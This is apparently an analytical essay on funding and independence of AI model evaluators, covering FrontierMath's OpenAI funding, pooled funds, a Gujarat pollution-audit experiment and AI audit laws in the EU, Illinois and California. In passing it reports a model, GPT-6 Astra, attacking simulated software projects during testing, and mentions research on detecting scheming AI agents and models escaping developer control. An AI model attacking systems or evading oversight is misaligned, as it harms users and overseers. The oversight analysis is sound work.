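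METR had no fee to lose, so money can't have influenced its report. The evaluators did want developers to keep giving them access, and that affected how they wrote. The report was still very damaging to OpenAI, which suggests that the effect was modest.

Embedding could strengthen or weaken this pressure. Evaluators with an office and a laptop at the company have more to lose than visitors do. But a company that removed METR's six staff after a harsh report would attract attention, especially after naming them publicly. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is easier to end quietly, because OpenAI could let the four months run out and choose someone else for the next phase. A longer minimum term, with a duty to explain any early ending, would protect evaluators better and would barely constrain a company that meant to keep them anyway.

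### Who pays the other evaluators

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes testing Anthropic's safeguards and checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said it would pay for this work directly because it was important and urgent. In the same post, it said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

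| Evaluator | Works with | Type | Who pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nonprofit | METR, mainly from donations |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Commercial | Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Nonprofit | Probably SecureBio |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Not public |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Not public |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Commercial | Not public |

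The entry for SecureBio is inferred from Anthropic's statement that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds. There seems to be no public statement of whether OpenAI pays the last three evaluators a fee. OpenAI is giving Apollo the computing power and tools it needs, which benefits Apollo but is also a practical necessity for testing unreleased models.

Knowing who paid, and how much, would help most in Apollo's case. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It can therefore sell services and take investors' money, and its two reports will be among the first tests of OpenAI's new terms. One line in each report would be enough to disclose the payer and the amount.

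Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. Turning down that much money is a point in favour of its independence. But Goodfire is assessing a company that has been a potential buyer, which would matter to readers of its findings even if OpenAI paid it nothing for the work.

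## Company money, paid directly or through a common fund

Anthropic pays Faculty directly but says that pooled or government sources should eventually fund evaluators. OpenAI's earlier payment to Epoch AI for a mathematics test shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test of its own models.

### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed non-disclosure agreements and followed rules, such as not emailing each other about the problems, to keep the answers out of models' training data. Most people, apparently including most contributors, thought only Epoch AI would have the answers.

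OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a final set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Clients usually own work they commission, but in this case the arrangement gave one developer access to the test problems before its models were tested on them.

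On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper the same day. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the answers until January 2025, after someone complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors hadn't known about the funding.

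Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its funder or the funder's access to the problems. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true, because Epoch AI could have mentioned a company without naming it, as it did with some of the mathematicians. The contract therefore explains why nobody heard OpenAI's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling the other contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

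The arrangement cast doubt on the o3 score because OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it had the solutions to. The simplest worry was that it had trained o3 on the answers. Commenters on the LessWrong post described a subtler one. A developer with its own copy of a benchmark can test dozens of trial models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Even if it never trains on the problems, the score will then overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar mathematics.

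OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought o3's December score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until testing o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. This didn't prove the December score false, since OpenAI had released a different version and had probably given the earlier one more computing time. But for four months, readers had no independent result to compare with OpenAI's.

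Some of the harm came from what OpenAI received for its money. It could practise on the test when its competitors couldn't, which would have been unfair even if Epoch AI had announced the deal on the first day. OpenAI could have paid for the problems without receiving the solutions.

Late disclosure did separate damage. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to help a developer measure and improve its models, but they never had the choice. Readers of the o3 announcement couldn't take OpenAI's access into account when judging the score. Some commenters said they would trust Epoch AI less in general. Earlier disclosure would have prevented most of this without changing who could see the answers.

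Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such agreements without being asked. It also kept the solutions to the final 50 problems from OpenAI. This provides a real but rough check, because each problem is worth two percentage points and luck alone could easily move a 25% score by six points either way. OpenAI also receives the text of those 50 problems and could, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve them.

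OpenAI is still a customer of Epoch AI, whose *Funders* page shows that in 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a tool that checks answers to unsolved problems. The benchmark now has other funding too, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for improvements. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on OpenAI's money. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, also tells its own readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

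### How a common fund separates the payer from the evaluator

A common fund is a separate body between the companies and the evaluators. It pools money from several payers and decides which evaluators to hire and what to ask them. If a common fund had paid for FrontierMath, OpenAI might have contributed alongside Google and Anthropic, but the fund would have owned the problems and no developer would have held the answers.

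How much separation a fund provides depends on its rules. An evaluator gains little independence if one company supplies most of the money or votes on the grants. A company that owns the results can keep them from the public. If contributors can leave at any time, one may stop paying after a harsh report. That risk puts pressure on the whole fund, whereas direct payment would put pressure on only one evaluator.

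| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Proposed AI Assessment Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on AI safety and evaluation | Research on alignment | Assessments of companies' models |
| Size | Over $10 million since 2023 | Over £27 million by February 2026 | About $10–50 million per large company |
| Who contributes | Four developers and several philanthropic donors | Governments, companies and philanthropic donors | Mainly AI companies |
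| Who chooses recipients | At first an independent administrator, now the developers' industry body | A panel, with each funder applying its own criteria | The fund, run by an independent nonprofit |
| Who owns the results | Not announced; first-round findings were to be public | Depends on the funder's agreement | Not specified |
| Can contributors leave? | Apparently yes | Apparently yes | Yes, unless a law requires payment |

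### The AI Safety Fund loses its independent administrator

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies, which were also the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, chose an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund. An advisory committee supporting Meridian was to include experts from AI companies as well as outsiders, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The companies therefore had some say in the fund from the start, though advising on grants gives less influence than choosing them.

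The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* set out the rules for the 2024 round. Meridian invited particular researchers to apply and promised to make their findings public. The fund would support only research on models that companies had already deployed, so an evaluator could use a grant to show that a public chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not to test an unreleased model.

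In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself. The developers' industry body now controls money that Meridian was supposed to manage independently of them. There is no sign that the companies arranged this, and it may have been the quickest way to keep making grants. The companies could restore the separation by hiring another outside administrator.

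The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients of just over $5 million in total, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, all of which have since agreed to evaluate either OpenAI or Anthropic. Apollo's grant was for ways to detect scheming by AI agents, which is close to what it is now examining at OpenAI. The fund had asked for proposals about a year earlier, while Meridian still ran it, so it is unclear whether Meridian or the Forum had more influence on the choices.

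The grants average less than $500,000, enough to pay for a project but not to sustain an evaluator. On its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Frontier Model Forum promises to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects and doesn't mention new contributions. In six months of 2026, METR alone raised about seven times the fund's original $10 million, so the fund is small more because of how much its contributors chose to give than because money for AI safety is scarce.

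### The Alignment Project's separate funders

The Alignment Project is larger and is led by a government body. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first partners, and Amazon offered up to £5 million of free cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other supporters include public bodies in Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funds.

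The first round funded about 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants first submitted a short outline. Those who passed worked with a research sponsor from the UK AI Security Institute to develop a full proposal, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). An independent panel then reviewed the applications, and each funder scored them by its own criteria, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants.

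Those separate criteria mean that the Alignment Project is only partly a common fund. A sample grant agreement from DSIT, the institute's parent government department, applies only to projects that DSIT funds. Other partners may use their own agreements with different terms. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR, for example, committed $1 million and funded four Canadian projects through its own programme (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If OpenAI's contribution works in the same way, OpenAI could favour research that suits its plans and might negotiate rights to the results. The partners could show whether it does by publishing which funder paid for each project and on what terms.

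The project's advisory board provides some outside judgement, with members such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. It also has links to developers through Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

These ties matter less than they would for an evaluator, because the grants support alignment research, which doesn't involve judging OpenAI. A more serious conflict could arise at the AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's models and also leads a project that benefits from OpenAI's money. The £5.6 million was for research grants and equals less than a tenth of the institute's annual budget. Seven months after OpenAI joined, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects, so the contribution evidently didn't prevent it from publishing an unfavourable result.

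The project may not last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" on its website for *The Alignment Project*, though it expected to run other academic grants. There seems to be no public explanation, and no sign that a company withdrew. Even with the government leading the project, researchers who had planned to apply that summer could not depend on the funding.

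### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

In the July 2025 Tech Policy Press article that used Enron as a warning, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a fund specifically for assessments of AI companies. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $20 billion on data centres and other long-term assets would pay $10 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

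An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and decide who was qualified to assess a model. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period, so that none became too comfortable with one client. They would also have a protected way to report interference. The proposal also includes access for assessors, with technical safeguards for company secrets.

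The payment formula is simple, but it could miss some of the most important companies. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud provider may have little capital spending, even if it trains models as powerful as its rivals'. Companies that own data centres would have to decide how much of their spending counts as general-purpose AI, and could understate it. A payment based on all spending to train and run frontier models, on owned or rented computers, would be fairer and harder to avoid.

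Koivula and Tlaie also want penalties for companies that retaliate against assessors. A voluntary fund could publicly name such a company or expel it, but an expelled company would no longer have to pay into the fund. The fund would need legal authority to impose stronger penalties.

They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the new fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management. Meridian had announced its closure the month before their article appeared. The closure shows that a fund's founding rules need a plan for replacing its administrator, though it doesn't make their suggestion wrong.

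### The Gujarat experiment

None of these funds has tested whether separating payers from evaluators makes reports more honest. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required highly polluting factories to submit an annual audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

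The rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm was allowed to audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

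Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

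1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
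4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

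| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows cover readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have picked passing numbers that were high enough to look plausible. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

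Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old ones. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarged the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

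The dirtiest plants probably changed most because the regulator penalized them most harshly. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one that narrowly failed.

### Why central payment can't take all the credit

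The experiment is limited evidence for common funds because it didn't test central payment separately. Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, and each change may have depended on the others. If a central pool had paid auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors would have had a reason to stay lenient to be picked again. If the researchers had assigned auditors but nobody had checked the readings, a plant could have bribed its auditor with little risk.

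The new fee was also nearly twice the old price. Auditors who did the work couldn't keep all of the increase, because proper sampling and travel cost about 26,000 rupees more than doing nothing. But better pay may have given them more to lose if the back-checks exposed them.

There is some evidence about the separate parts of the new rules. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution at plants under these rules as soon as their pay depended on accuracy, even though reported pollution there had been falling. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the comparison is over time, and something else could have changed at the start of the second year. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that, at plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check.

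The central pool also differed from a common fund in that the researchers raised the money and the plants under the new rules paid nothing into it. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when companies fund the pool and can threaten to stop.

### What carries over to AI

Back-checks are the easiest part to copy. A fund could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model, without telling the first evaluator which ones. This would catch bias as well as honest mistakes, including setup errors like those the AI Security Institute found in its own tests. Shared software such as Inspect would make the repeat tests cheaper. But the developer would have to give both teams the same access and keep the tested version available until the second team had finished.

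Accuracy bonuses would work for fewer kinds of evaluation. Two teams can measure how often a model completes a hacking task and compare the numbers, but METR's judgement that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low can't be checked in the same way. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could also discourage an evaluator who notices something everyone else has missed.

Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and few groups can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, and that seems right for embedded evaluators. A fund could assign an evaluator to a company for two or three years and then move it to another. The evaluator would have time to learn, and the company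 couldn't choose a friendlier replacement.

Gujarat also required its audits by law. A plant that refused one risked closure, although about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted no report in a given year. Most AI evaluations depend on the developer's consent. A common fund could pay for an honest report on a dangerous model, but whether the developer then fixed the model would depend on how regulators or customers responded to the report.

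### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980 to study how air pollution affects health, shows that government and industry can fund research together for decades. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, has traditionally supplied about half of the institute's core budget, and makers of vehicles and engines have supplied the other half. Before 1980, the two sides had been dismissing each other's studies. Manufacturers also had a legal duty to show that new emission controls didn't create unreasonable health risks, so they had a reason to pay for evidence that the EPA would believe.

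The institute keeps its sponsors away from the main decisions. They can suggest subjects to study, but an independent board governs the institute. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor fired on President Nixon's orders. One committee of scientists selects the studies. Another, which had no part in selecting them, reviews the results and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the researchers' report. The institute publishes results whether or not they show harm, and it doesn't recommend regulations.

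The Health Effects Institute's best-known test came from a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed about 8,000 adults. The study, published in 1993, found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted of the six cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for differences such as smoking. The EPA used it, along with a larger study based on American Cancer Society data, to support new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

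The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team compared samples of the original records with the computer files, repeated the calculations, and tested other methods and explanations. In its 2000 report, the team found a 28% difference in death rates, almost the same as Harvard's figure. It also found complications, including a stronger effect among people with less education and a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide in the larger study. Vehicle makers had helped pay for a report that largely supported the evidence behind stricter regulation.

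The reanalysis didn't end the political dispute, and a congressional committee was still demanding the data in 2013. But it gave people who distrusted Harvard a second opinion without exposing the participants' records. An AI fund could arrange the same kind of review when a developer redacts the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion. A second team would examine the evidence in confidence and report whether it supports the conclusion.

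The comparison has limits. Researchers need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, whereas they can measure a city's air without a carmaker's. A finding about traffic pollution also affects the whole car industry, while a bad result for GPT-6 Astra would mainly affect OpenAI, giving it more reason than its competitors to leave the fund. The reanalysis also took about three years, and a developer would have replaced its model several times before an AI fund finished a study that long.

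The Health Effects Institute also benefits from getting most of its money from both a regulator and the regulated companies, since each has a reason to object if the other gains too much influence. A joint AI fund would be less balanced if its government partner mainly wanted the country's AI companies to succeed. Adding philanthropic donors with no shares in those companies would help, as would limiting each contributor to a small part of the budget.

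## Audits required by law: who pays when testing is compulsory

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can withhold its next model from that evaluator, as in the Northfield example. If the law required audits, the developer could still drop Northfield, but it would have to let another auditor in or risk a penalty, so punishing one evaluator would no longer end the scrutiny.

A law that requires an audit may still let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's old rules let factories do this for pollution audits, and the auditors often reported false readings. The European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws that handle this problem in different ways, and the US Congress is considering a bill.

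| Law | Status and timing | Who is covered | What must be checked | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model's risks, by the developer; the European Commission can also test it | Developer for its own tests; Commission for official ones | No general duty to publish test results |
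| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety framework | Developer | Summary and redacted audit report |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; state criteria due by January 2028 | Auditors that want a state designation | Nothing compulsory | Developer may choose and pay | The state's criteria |
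| California AB 1405 | Enacted; applies from January 2029 | Anyone selling audits of AI compliance with state law | Nothing by itself; sets rules for such audits | Developer may choose and pay | Register of auditors; the report goes to the client |
| US FRONTIER Act | **Proposed only** | Developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending | Compliance with the developer's framework; for the largest, also whether the framework is good enough | Commerce Department would license assessors of the largest developers | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |

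### The EU's power to demand a model

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. The developer must test the model and reduce the risks it finds. A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice also promises to use qualified outside evaluators that it chooses, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or no suitable evaluator is available.

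The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask a developer for documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Public money funds the evaluation, and this is the only enacted law of the four that gives the developer no control over either the funding or the choice of evaluator.

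These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used them to obtain a model. Developers may have handed over what it asked for because they knew it could compel them. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it might not cover one like Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company released only to American organisations.

The AI Office buys some of the expertise it needs to use these powers. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided by type of risk. METR's paid advice on loss of control is part of this outside help. The AI Office sets the task and the EU pays, so the contractor doesn't need a fee from a developer.

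But the contract doesn't give METR the AI Office's legal powers, and METR still needs companies' permission for the rest of its work. Suppose METR's advice helped the AI Office fine Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't cancel the European contract, but unless a rule barred retaliation, it could end the arrangement under which six METR staff work inside the company.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

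Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The engrossed version that preceded the signed law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit duty starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

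Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Every year it must hire an auditor to check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other safety and transparency rules. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, so the audit could examine the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face hack.

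Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the bill as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to test a model, and it lets the company write most of the standard. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will ask each new model 50 questions about viruses, and they do. The company has kept its promise even if the questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous model. An auditor could recommend better compliance procedures, but the bill doesn't require them to judge whether the framework is strong enough.

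The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. This legal right of access is the law's main advantage over voluntary evaluation. The company may restrict note-taking, impose confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The bill has no procedure for settling disputes over whether a record is necessary.

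The auditor has weaker rights over publication. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions", and it must describe and justify what it removes. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials can ask to see the report, but the bill allows the same redactions in their copy. The bill also gives the auditor no explicit right to dispute a redaction publicly, a right METR has under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic. An Illinois auditor could therefore see more than METR is guaranteed to see but be able to say less about it.

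A company that doesn't have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that wanted to hide something very damaging might prefer to pay the fine, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general would cost it more than the fine.

### California registers auditors, and Congress may license them

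California has regulated auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year, they must report to the state any funding changes that bear on their independence.

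The main incentive to use such an auditor is legal protection. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, though the audit doesn't decide the case. Connecticut's pilot scheme has a similar incentive, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Developers that expect a bad result can still avoid the audit, so those that volunteer may be the ones that least need checking.

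California's AB 1405 will matter more if the state later makes audits compulsory. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI compliance with California law must register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the auditor's duties, which include keeping the evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

The proposed federal law would go further than Illinois. Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and spending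 of at least $10 billion.

Large developers would have to undergo annual audits of whether they follow their own frameworks, as in Illinois. According to BillTrack50, very large developers would also face assessments of whether those frameworks reduce catastrophic risk enough. Kalkar and colleagues report that these assessments would happen every six months. The assessment is a much better check on safety than the audit because the assessor could object, for example, that a developer's 50 test questions about viruses were too easy.

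The Commerce Department would license the assessors. Licensing would establish which assessors are qualified, but a company allowed to choose among them could still look for the most lenient. Kalkar and colleagues use credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, government-designated agencies rated securities for the banks that sold them, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

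### Safeguards when the client pays

The main proposals for keeping auditors independent address most of the same issues as these laws, but are stricter in several places. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, calls for auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for an auditor willing to accept a narrower task. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and openness. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its rule that people should withdraw from an assessment if they or their immediate family own shares in the company.

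An auditor who also advises a client may audit leniently to protect the advisory work. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking systems they helped design or run, and from auditing when a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as such an interest. This matters for evaluators like Faculty, whose owner is a consulting firm.

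**Cooling-off periods.** *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a waiting period for people who move between audit firms and AI companies in either direction. California has enacted one only for people moving from a company to an auditor, who can't be assigned to their former employer if they worked there on the same subject within the previous 12 months. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so a lead auditor could start job talks with the developer days after signing a favourable report.

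Financial auditing shows why rules should also cover staff who move from a regulator to the firms it inspects. KPMG hired staff from the body that inspects auditors, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct. AI regulators may face the same problem, since they recruit from a small group of specialists whom audit firms also want.

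Kalkar and colleagues would let an auditor conclude that there was not enough evidence to judge. Otherwise, a developer could get a better result by withholding its worst log. If it refused to share one of ten requested logs because it was too sensitive, a report on the other nine might look like a pass. Under their proposal, auditors would also list the evidence they need before testing starts, and a neutral body with binding powers would settle disputes over access.

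AB 1405 contains a weaker form of this idea. It requires an auditor to report material gaps in the evidence but doesn't say how those gaps should affect the overall result. The duty is still valuable because legal authority doesn't guarantee that an auditor will receive the records. Michigan's state auditor had a clear public mandate to examine an algorithm used for unemployment benefits, but the agency depended on the outside company that had built the algorithm. The agency failed to provide complete and timely data, so the auditor could not do the job properly.

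### Two payments in financial auditing

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the client's board, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, though the money still comes from the client.

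The law also requires public companies to pay a separate fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator that inspects auditors' work. Brokers and dealers later had to pay it too. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB. A company that doesn't pay can face legal action.

Suppose a company pays its auditor $2 million and must also pay a $50,000 fee that helps fund inspections of audits. The auditor wants to keep the client, so it is tempted to approve doubtful accounts, but an inspector may later open the file and ask what evidence supported that decision. The company can replace its auditor, but it can't avoid the fee or choose a different inspector. The inspections therefore give the auditor a reason to be careful, even though the company still pays for the audit.

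*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States according to whether their countries allowed American inspections. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls and issued more warnings that clients might fail. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) finds that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more.

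This is fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits, though countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways. Inspection has not made bad audits rare. The PCAOB found that auditors had too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

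AI laws contain parts of this system. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering its law. This levy resembles the PCAOB fee, but the engrossed bill doesn't require the state to inspect the auditors' work. California can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, but the public won't know enough to complain about an audit that only the client has read. Illinois could use its levy to pay a second team to re-examine a few audits each year, with full access to the auditors' files. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB for this purpose.

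Kalkar and colleagues would also put the first payment out of the company's control. Companies would have to pay into a common fund and, unlike contributors to a voluntary fund, couldn't stop paying after a harsh report. The fund's administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. There is a precedent in medicine, where American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

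The paper proposes setting aside part of the fund for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages and never pay them more for finding more faults. Two of the plan's proposers, Chowdhury and Kalkar, work for an evaluation company that could gain business from compulsory audits. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to give companies and the public a say in setting the fees, though not a reason to reject the plan.

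### Objections to compulsory audits

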